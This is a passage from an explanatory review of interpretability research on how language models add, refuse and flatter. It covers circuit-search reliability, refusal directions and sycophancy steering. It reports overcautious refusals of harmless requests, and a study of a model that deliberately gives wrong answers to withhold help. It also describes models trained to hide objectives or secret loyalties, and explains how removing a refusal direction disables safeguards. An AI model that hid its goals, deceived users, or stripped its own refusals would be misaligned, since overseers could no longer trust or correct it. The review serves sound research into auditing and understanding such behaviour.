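Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The clock multiplies sines and cosines to get the angle of the sum. The pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which lies inside the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On a twelve-hour clock face, 3 + 10 and 5 + 8 both come to 1. The midpoints of these pairs lie on opposite sides of the centre, on the same line through it. Every pair that sums to 1 has its midpoint on that line, so the network can find the sum by identifying which pair of opposite "slices" contains the midpoint. This takes only an operation like an absolute value, which an MLP layer can easily compute, rather than multiplication.

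The method works poorly when two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are different. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

The algorithms predict different logits for a candidate answer c:

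clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, the second cosine in the pizza formula is 1, so the logit depends on how far apart a and b are, unlike the logit in the clock formula. With one circle left in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

An explanation can therefore fit fairly well and still describe the wrong algorithm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also shows this with artificial logits for addition modulo 31. Clock terms explained 81% of the variance in logits made with the pizza formula, and pizza terms explained 81% of the variance in logits made with the clock formula. Checking whether the other algorithm's terms improved the fit distinguished the two. In the paper's trained networks, adding pizza terms to the clock terms raised the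 explained variance by at most 0.12 percentage points, compared with 19 points for the artificial pizza logits.

Two later papers dispute the distinction between the clock and pizza algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained networks and examined the inputs to groups of neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. They conclude that the networks use the same algorithm and that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which determines a number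 from its remainders.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the networks mainly by their logits and how the logits respond to each input, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues focus on what enters the neurons. Two networks could form the same disc but compute their logits from it differently. Researchers still disagree about how a one-layer network adds, so a proposed circuit for sycophancy in a model with billions of weights deserves more caution, even if it scores well.

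### How many explanations pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of one network satisfy the usual criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

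The researchers listed every possible circuit in the network, ran each one by itself and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these, they then listed every interpretation that fit the activations, where an interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron. There were 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in reverse, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

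These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations, and they don't require circuits to be minimal, so some circuits may differ only in parts that do nothing. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But even if most of the 45,543 interpretations are trivial variants, different algorithms still met the criteria for the same network.

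Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. If an explanation only has to predict the network's behavior and help people control it, several can be good enough. That may satisfy someone who wants to steer a model away from flattery, but it's less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model deceives people, because one explanation might include a representation of what the user believes and another might not.

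In small language models, two groups of neurons with no members in common can each be enough to change which answer the model prefers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their values with those from a question asking only for the country. This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Across three small models, replacing all 12 changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. He measured this from logits and didn't check the separate subsets by generating text.

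### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Researchers usually choose between competing circuits by their faithfulness, and Miller and colleagues had already shown how much that score depends on the method used to disable the rest of the network. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the score at least ranks circuits correctly. It compared pairs of circuits of the same size on a faithfulness score, based on how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, and on how often the circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts (or, for one task, a valid answer).

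On four tasks in pretrained language models, including name-copying, the circuit with the better score did worse on new prompts in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method. The gap was usually small, averaging about 1 to 2 percentage points, but it could be much larger when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero instead of using values from other prompts. On one InterpBench network, scoring with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version. On average, the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

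Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement values. The parts inside a circuit still read from the parts outside it, so unfamiliar values outside can disrupt one circuit more than another. To test this, they took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored some of the outside values from the intact model. For 96 of the pairs, they found a set of values that reversed the ranking when restored.

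A circuit can agree with the model on new prompts without being the real mechanism. For each of ten networks with known mechanisms, one search method found between 25 and 30 different circuits, all the same size as the known one. On all ten networks, these circuits agreed with the model on new prompts at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. Since they differed from one another, nearly all of them must have been wrong about at least some connections.

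In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues replace a single score with statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. They tested six circuits from earlier research. The circuits that people had built into networks met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Such tests can expose a weak claim, but several different circuits could pass them.

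### Planted traits and blind audits

For intent-defined behaviours, the nearest thing to an answer key is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted trait. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the systems that score replies during training, would rate highly. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model without telling them its objective. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, conversations that probed the model, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, failed.

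*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this exercise into a benchmark of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as sycophantic deference or secret loyalty to a country, and doesn't disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model being investigated. Models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples of the behaviour, and stronger training against disclosure made audits harder.

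In these exercises, researchers know which trait they trained for, but not the mechanism that produces it. Suppose they train a model on thousands of replies that agree with the user. The model might learn to find the user's opinion and repeat it, to open with approval and then continue consistently, or to predict which answer the user will like. All three would produce similar replies on the training prompts. If the planted trait involves a belief, researchers also have to check that the model holds it.

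InterpBench's training penalises a network for having the wrong internal values, while training a model on sycophantic replies penalises only what it writes. Someone could in principle write a small program for flattery and train a network to follow it internally. That would be a useful test of whether search methods can find a flattery circuit, but it wouldn't show that ordinary chat models flatter people the same way.

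Model organisms also let researchers compare the model before and after they plant the trait. A circuit that works equally well in both is probably not specific to the trait. An audit doesn't require even this comparison, because an auditor can correctly name the hidden behaviour without knowing how the model produces it.

### Checks that need no known mechanism

When the true mechanism is unknown, researchers can still test a circuit by using it to predict what the model will do on new prompts. The prediction has to depend on a detail of the circuit, not just on the definition of the behaviour. For a sycophancy circuit that detects the user's opinion, predicting that the answer will change when the opinion does is a weak test, because any sycophantic model would do that. If the circuit detects opinions only from phrases like "I'm fairly sure", a better prediction is that an opinion the user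 merely hints at won't affect the answer. A failed prediction would count against the circuit, while a successful one would rule out explanations that fit only the original prompts. With a strategic deceiver, the prediction could fail simply because the model detected the test.

Selective interventions test whether disabling a circuit changes the target behaviour and leaves others alone. Disabling a sycophancy circuit should reduce flattering agreement without changing sincere agreement with true claims. This test can rule out circuits that just produce the word "Yes", or that the model needs for all its answers. The neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found did well on such tests. But a selective effect doesn't show that the circuit computes the intention to flatter. Disabling the part of the model that reads the user's opinion would reduce flattery, but it would also prevent the model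 from politely disagreeing with that opinion. Like a transfer test, this check needs correctly labelled examples of flattering and sincere agreement.

Researchers often compare removing a circuit with removing random sets of the same number of parts, to check that similar damage elsewhere wouldn't have the same effect. Yavuz shows that a circuit can pass this test without any sign that it carries information specific to the question. In a small model that answered multiple-choice questions about capitals, zeroing 12 chosen neurons cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also did almost nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model needed the neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried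 information about any particular capital.

A random control could mislead in the same way for sycophancy or deception. A stronger control takes replacement values from a similar prompt. If a circuit carries the user's opinion, values from a different question where the user favours the same option shouldn't change the answer, but values from a question where the user favours the other option should. Passing this test would be good evidence that the circuit carries the opinion, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses that opinion to please the user or as evidence about the answer.

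Agreement between independent methods can rule out that a result is a quirk of one search. Such agreement is uncommon even on tasks with known answers, where Li and Subramani's two search methods usually found quite different circuits. Disagreement is therefore no more evidence against a sycophancy circuit than against other circuits, though it does make any single result less convincing. Methods can also agree because they share a mistake. When Geng and colleagues compared circuits from automatic searches on the four pretrained-model tasks, three scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in about 8% of comparisons.

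For behaviours defined by intent, such as lying, the mistake two methods are most likely to share is in the labels. If researchers label honest errors as lies, two methods that start from the same examples may agree on a circuit for making errors. Their agreement would be more informative if they also used different evidence. For example, one could start from labelled replies, and the other could compare a model before and after researchers deliberately gave it the trait.

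## Refusal: what circuit studies have found

Refusal ought to be the easiest of the three behaviours to explain with a circuit. Labelling a response as a refusal depends less on the model's beliefs and aims than labelling it as sycophantic or deceptive, and researchers can collect plenty of examples by asking for things the model won't help with. Researchers have been looking for a refusal circuit since at least 2023, and the early searches found parts of a model that could cause refusals but no compact circuit that accounted for them. The best-known result since then concerns a direction in the model's activations.

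### The first searches

In 2023, two of the researchers who later found the refusal direction tried activation patching on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat. Every prompt had the form "Tell me how to make a ...", ending in one of 16 harmful or 16 harmless objects. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

Researchers copied internal values from harmful prompts into harmless ones. Changing the object's token in the early layers turned a request about a pie into one about a bomb, which changed the refusal score as expected. They were more surprised by a strong effect at a bracket in the formatting that follows the user's message. Six attention heads contributed most to the signal there. Patching only these heads, with their outputs doubled, made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Its reply still treated the request as being about a pie, but said that pies could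 promote unhealthy eating.

The six heads were sufficient to trigger refusal but not necessary for it. Turning them down on harmful prompts didn't stop the refusals, so the researchers concluded that other pathways could trigger refusal too. If they had only pasted values from harmful prompts into runs on harmless ones, the six heads might have looked like the whole circuit.

*Forbidden Facts* (2023) studied a simpler conflict in the same model. The researchers told the model to complete a factual statement truthfully but forbade it to say the correct answer. If the forbidden word is "Paris", for example, the model has to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with something else. The researchers split the model into 1,057 components and ranked them by how much they helped suppress the forbidden word. Together, 41 components, or about 4%, could reliably produce the full suppression. But these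 components were quite varied, and many relied on faulty rules of thumb, one of which the researchers exploited with handwritten prompts.

Avoiding a forbidden word is close to an algorithmic task, because anyone can check whether the model has said the word, but the mechanism was still messy. Some of the difficulty of explaining refusal may therefore come from how chat models learn to withhold an answer, rather than from the role of intent in what counts as refusal.

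*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, a short unpublished study by Tan, used three pairs of prompts that differed by a single word, such as a request for a plan to start a gang or a business. Patching had an effect only at the word that differed up to about layer 6, and only at the last token before the reply after layer 12. The information had to move between those layers, so Tan examined the 48 attention heads there and found eight that attended strongly from the last token to the word that differed. Replacing these heads' values on the harmful prompts with their values from the harmless prompts moved the refusal score 90% of the way to its level on the harmless prompts.

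The reverse swap moved the score 70% of the way towards refusal, but the model then refused only one of the three harmless requests. On more varied prompts, disabling the eight heads didn't seem to reduce refusals, and Tan suspects that the heads matter only for this prompt format. Patching single components mostly had no effect, apparently because many components contribute to refusal and others compensate when one is missing. Tan calls the study largely negative and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists. Three pairs of prompts are weak evidence for such a general doubt, but the study does show that a circuit can look convincing on matched prompts and fail on others.

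### A direction that many components write to

Arditi and colleagues, who found the refusal direction, also started by looking for a circuit. Patching gave them a rough outline but little insight, so they looked for a single internal variable that many different harmful requests might affect. They tested this on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts with the fewest side effects.

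Removing this direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, so refusal depends on it. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. Removing the direction usually had little effect on tests of knowledge and mathematics, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell consistently.

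A direction can be necessary even when none of the components that write to it are. The residual stream is a sum, so the strength of the direction r is a sum of contributions from the components:

r · h = r · o₁ + r · o₂ + … + r · oₙ

Here h is the residual stream, leaving out the original token vector, and each o is what one component has written to it. Suppose 20 components each contribute 1 on a harmful prompt, and the model refuses whenever the total exceeds 10. Disabling six of them leaves 14, so the model still refuses. Adding the same six at double strength to a harmless prompt gives 12, so the model refuses that too. Removing the direction brings the total to zero, whichever components contributed. This invented example fits the pattern of the 2023 results.

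The researchers acknowledged that they didn't know how the model computes the direction from a request, or how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal. A circuit would answer both questions. They also didn't claim that the direction represents refusal, since it might represent harm or danger instead.

### Recognising harm and declining to help

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need cases where the two come apart. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They examined the residual stream at two tokens, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the formatting after it. At each, they compared a new request's vector h with the averages for correctly refused and correctly accepted requests:

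s = cos(h, average for refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless requests)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive s therefore means the request is closer to the harmful requests that were refused.

At the end of the user's request, harmful requests that the model later accepted were mostly grouped with the harmful ones, and harmless requests that it later refused were grouped with the harmless ones. At the end of the formatting, requests were grouped by whether the model went on to accept or refuse them. Without the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%.

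The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions had different effects. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with the agreeable answer "Certainly" meaning yes. If adding a direction made the model classify a harmless request as harmful, the model should answer "Certainly."

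| Direction added to a harmless request | When asked to carry out the request | When asked whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usually complies | "No" |
| Harmfulness | More likely to refuse | More likely to say "Certainly" |
| Refusal | More likely to refuse | Usually still says "No" |

The two directions therefore have different effects, and the refusal direction seems to encourage negative replies without changing the model's judgement of the request. This difference is better evidence than the low cosine similarity, because the two explanations predict different results here. The harmfulness direction also caused refusals much less effectively than the refusal direction in two of the three models, so recognising harm doesn't automatically lead to refusing.

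Explaining why a model refused involves at least two questions, how it detects harm and how it produces a refusal. A circuit search that starts from the refusal direction may answer the second but miss cases where the model detects harm and answers anyway. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get around refusals reduced the refusal signal, but the model's internal state still resembled its state for harmful requests.

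### One direction or several

Another complication is that the refusal direction isn't unique. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimising their effects instead of subtracting averages. A direction had to increase refusals when added and reduce them when removed, while leaving replies to harmless requests nearly unchanged. The researchers found whole cones of such directions:

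r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

The vectors b are at right angles to one another, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights should also control refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Two directions at right angles, r and v, can still affect each other across layers. Removing v from the residual stream at one layer doesn't change the strength of r there, but the next layer may read v and write to r. Suppose r has strength 2, v has strength 4, and the next layer adds half of v's strength to r. Then r rises to 4 if v is present and stays at 2 if v has been removed. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

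They therefore looked for pairs of directions that pass a stricter test, in which removing either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the residual stream unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that nearly passed and still controlled refusal, though each was generally weaker than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, which suggests that they aren't just copies of one signal.

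An optimiser may find directions that can change refusal but that the model rarely uses. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that specially optimised text could weaken one of the independent directions, though ordinary requests might not affect it. They also trained every direction towards the same target replies, generated using the original refusal direction, and acknowledge that this may have limited the range of mechanisms they could find.

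*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* tests whether different reasons for refusing have different directions. It covers 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals to help with crimes, to give professional advice, to answer vague questions and to do things the model can't do, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless requests. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the directions for different kinds of refusal were typically 0.4 to 0.6, with some pairs close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine close to zero, so these directions are related but clearly different. Most of them came from subtracting the same set of harmless prompts, which probably makes them look somewhat more alike.

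Steering Gemma along any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often it refused. The researchers built a test set on which the unsteered model refused exactly half the harmful requests and half the harmless ones, and steering along any of the directions raised both rates to at least 92%. Rates that high could hide differences between the directions, but weaker steering also gave a similar trade-off between the two rates. The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. The kinds of refusal shared a small core of sparse autoencoder features, and each also had more specialised ones, which may explain both the similar rates and the different wording.

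After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Refusing to help with a burglary and refusing to predict tomorrow's lottery numbers therefore seem to share part of their mechanism, but the safety direction doesn't fully account for the second kind of refusal.

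The figures for safety refusals are harder to interpret. The paper says they collapse when the safety direction is removed, but on a pooled test set, removing it changed only 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals, depending on the model. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal changed 69.5% to 87.1%. Geometry explains some of this advantage. If 11 directions of equal length all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, their average has a cosine of about 0.74 with each. That hardly seems enough to explain Gemma's jump from 1.8% to 81.1%, so the evidence for a shared component is stronger than the evidence that the safety direction alone captures it.

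### How steering travels through the network

Later circuit studies often start from the refusal direction. One example is the 699-edge circuit that rebuilds the direction's value in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied what happens after steering. They scored next-token preferences in steered and unsteered runs, as the Qwen study did for its own steering circuits. In three small models, between 8% and 11% of the edges recovered 85% of the steering effect, while the edges outside the circuit recovered almost none of it.

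The researchers then repeated the search in two of the models with steering vectors from three training methods. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their edges. Each circuit also worked well with the other vectors, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This may help explain why steering along different refusal directions has similar results, since different vectors can act through the same later components.

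Cheng and colleagues tested whether steering works by changing where heads attend or what they copy (their values). At each step, they ran the model without steering, saved its attention weights and used them in the steered run. This made steering only 8.83% less effective on average, while freezing the values in the same way made it 64% less effective. Steering therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy rather than where they attend.

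Ordinary refusal may well depend more on where heads attend than steered refusal does. When a user asks about a gang, information about the word "gang" has to reach the end of the prompt, and Tan's eight heads appeared to carry it there. Steering adds the refusal vector at every token, so no head has to move it from another token. Steering circuits, including those that Cheng and colleagues found, can therefore leave out the steps by which the model identifies a harmful request.

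*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that, in four models, 28–48% of the components upstream of the refusal direction could reproduce 88–101% of the steering effect. This reduces the number of components to explain, but still leaves many. The components that best distinguished harmful from harmless content were attention layers, whereas Tan found that MLP layers wrote much of the refusal signal in Gemma 2B.

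*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Jie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two chat models have redundant refusal features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed. These resemble the backup heads in the name-copying circuit, so this kind of redundancy isn't specific to refusal.

### Training methods and the circuits they produce

Even the same base model can refuse in different ways depending on its training. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three training methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. The first, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate good replies. The second is a variant of the first that adds written reasoning about whether the request is safe. The third, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the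 direction from training with reasoning.

The components with the largest effects also changed. In the table, a positive number means the component promotes refusal, and a negative number means it works against it.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Training with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | One MLP layer dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread across MLP layers |
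| Gemma | Similar positive effects across components | Uneven effects, largest in MLP layers | Similar positive effects across components |
| Qwen | Late MLP layers promote refusal | One late MLP layer strongly opposes refusal (−0.36) | Late MLP layers promote refusal |

Some of these component rankings are unstable. When the researchers resampled the prompts, agreement between Gemma's rankings was 0.93 (1 is perfect agreement) after training with reasoning, but only 0.45 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.39 after ORPO. Changes in order are unsurprising when Gemma's components all have similar effects. Two runs of the same ORPO-trained Gemma also gave different results on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, with one run refusing and the other not, which adds noise to any comparison.

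The researchers tried to keep the training data the same, but ORPO needs paired replies, so it used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. The trained models also behave differently. Gemma refused 36.0% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.8% after training with reasoning. Because training changed both the mechanism and the behaviour, the experiment doesn't clearly show two circuits producing the same refusals. Still, someone who finds a refusal circuit in one chat model has little reason to expect the same components to matter in another, even if both started from the same base model.

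### Refusals that form during reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they don't have to decide whether to refuse before the first word. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point where four such models decide. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and five final replies from each chain. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

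The researchers compared the variation in scores across all 25 replies with the variation among replies that shared a reasoning chain. Suppose every reply from one chain scores 0 and every reply from another scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 across both chains but zero within each, so the choice of chain determines the result. In all four models, fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation. The reasoning therefore affects whether the model refuses, at least on prompts where the outcome isn't already certain.

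To find out where in the chain this happens, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first few sentences and let the model rewrite the rest, using 32 prompts for each of two models. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. Two openings with nearly the same meaning gave average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the outcome usually became clear more gradually. The researchers chose prompts on which different chains led to different outcomes, so these patterns may not hold for requests that a model almost always refuses.

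The written reasoning can also preserve a decision when researchers steer the model by changing its activations. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that, in the same DeepSeek model, steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when the researchers removed it. When the model rewrote its reasoning during steering, it reversed 94% of refusals. The new reasoning kept 48% of this effect after the steering stopped.

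A circuit for one token can't capture all of this, because the model writes part of its decision into the text and then reads it back. The circuit might explain how a sentence such as "someone is asking me to do something illegal" leads to a refusal, but researchers would also have to explain why the model wrote that sentence. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models that don't reason first. Removing the direction also typically lowered scores on ordinary reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

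### Tracing one refusal at a time

Attribution graphs avoid the search for a circuit that covers every refusal. Each graph traces how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, build it from a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component called a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP layers. They train the transcoder to approximate what those layers write, using features whose meaning people can often recognise. The nodes of the graph include the features that are active on the prompt, and the edges show how much each one contributes to later features or to the output:

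contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight connecting it to the later one

If a feature for weapons has an activation of 3 and its connection to a feature for harmful requests has a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the second feature's input. The method needs no corrupted prompt, which removes one of the choices that make refusal circuits hard to compare. But the replacement model only approximates the original, so researchers have to check the graph by intervening on the original model. The method also takes the attention weights as given and doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular word.

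*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the user spells out "bomb" letter by letter and asks for instructions, and the model refuses. The graph traces the steps leading to "I", the first token of the refusal. The model combines the letters into the word, which activates features related to bombs and weapons. These activate features for harmful requests and refusals, which make "I" more likely. The graphs for a direct request and for a partly successful attempt to get around the refusal look broadly similar.

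This account describes intermediate steps between a dangerous word and the start of a refusal, which the work on directions did not. It also fits the evidence that models recognise harm before they decline. But three related requests about bombs can't establish that the same path handles requests about fraud or medical advice, let alone questions the model is unable to answer. To test that, researchers would have to compare many graphs and decide which differences matter. The account also explains only why the reply starts with "I", and the model might still give partial help in the rest of the reply.

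In November 2025, Anthropic researchers examined a less obvious way of withholding help. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, each paired with a statement that the user intended to cause harm. These statements lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers wanted to know whether the model still represented the correct answer when it gave the wrong one, and whether it was withholding the correct answer deliberately.

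A model guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so if a harmful statement lowered accuracy from a high level to 50%, it might only have confused the model. Accuracy well below 50% would suggest that the model was using the correct answer to choose the wrong one, though a bias towards particular answers could also cause this. A deliberate wrong answer is both a refusal and a deception. It contains no apology for a refusal score to detect, so this kind of refusal is harder to label.

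### Whether refusal is a counterexample

Refusal is a good counterexample to the strongest form of the general argument, that behaviours defined by context and intent have no simple counterpart inside a model. In each of 13 models, researchers used a simple method and a few hundred prompts to find a single direction that strongly affected refusal. Later work complicated the interpretation of this direction but didn't overturn the finding that it has a causal effect. Researchers also used the direction to make predictions that could have failed, such as that adding it would make a model refuse to discuss yoga.

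The refusal direction is a weaker counterexample to the claim that these behaviours resist circuit analysis. In name-copying, researchers worked out what each main group of attention heads does. For refusal, they can measure and change this direction, which is an important internal variable, but many components contribute to it, and which ones matter depends on the training method. The circuits built around the direction narrow down the relevant components but explain little about how the model recognises a harmful request. Attribution graphs come closer to explaining this, but only for one prompt at a time.

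The variety of requests and the redundancy of the mechanisms seem to explain more of these difficulties than intent does. Even avoiding a forbidden word involved a messy mechanism in the same model, and name-copying also has backup components. Intent becomes a serious problem mainly in borderline cases, such as partial answers and deliberate mistakes, which most studies exclude or misclassify.

Refusal may also have been unusually easy to study because of how companies trained chat models. Many refusals begin with the same few words, and a model without a chain of thought has to choose those words immediately after the user's message. Researchers therefore know where to look, and the refusal signal is strong there. Reasoning models can take many sentences to decide whether to refuse, and the refusal direction controls them less reliably. Sycophancy usually has no standard opening, since a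 flattering answer can begin like any other.

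## Sycophancy: what circuit studies have found

Before researchers can look for the mechanism behind sycophancy, they have to work out which agreeing answers to count.

### Asking about both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows why a test for sycophancy should present both sides of an opinion. When a user told Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that books are better than movies, the model agreed 90% of the time, which on its own would look like sycophancy. But when the user said that movies are better than books, the model disagreed about as often, so it seems to have a stable preference for books.

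Buchan wrote a pair of opposite statements on each of 25 topics. Six were matters of taste (cats or dogs), seven were opinions where training might have given the model a preference (remote or office work), six were common misconceptions and six were settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth. The prompt told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, give its genuine opinion and answer yes or no. Buchan called a topic sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, five of them matters of taste, and the model's average agreement on these was 93%. On settled facts, it agreed with the false statement less than 6% of the time.

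Buchan then built a steering direction by taking the model's average activations before disagreeing answers and subtracting its average activations before agreeing ones. Adding this direction at layer 8 reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with true statements by 14%, from a similar starting rate, so the model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round. A test that used only false statements would have missed this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

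The two kinds of agreement looked different inside the model. The main directions of variation in their activations had a similarity of 0.15 (1 means identical), compared with 0.32 when Buchan split the same activations at random. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both. Buchan suggests the distinction might be clear in a few attention heads but diluted in the residual stream, where all their outputs add up. In that case, interventions on single heads should be more selective. Alternatively, the difference might arise only as the model writes its reply.

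Agreeing with both sides doesn't show why the model agrees. Without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5%, so the model may have often agreed because it was playing that role. One topic, the ethics of zoos, also looked sycophantic, but steering reduced agreement by only 24%, not the 72% that Buchan's formula predicted. Buchan suspects that training gave the model a view on zoos that merely resembles sycophancy.

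### False agreement, true agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used questions with known answers, so they could separate the two kinds of agreement by definition. Let c be the user's claim, y the model's answer and y\* the correct answer:

sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y\*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y\*

A model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers 5 after a user says that 18 − 12 is 5. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, which removes most errors that the user's opinion didn't cause. They also added praise such as "You are brilliant" to some replies, whether or not the user's claim was true.

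Researchers computed difference-of-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in several models. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both. Steering towards sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the two side effects averaged 1.0 point. Praise was less cleanly separable in Llama-3.1-8B, where the corresponding figures were 38.8 and 7.9.

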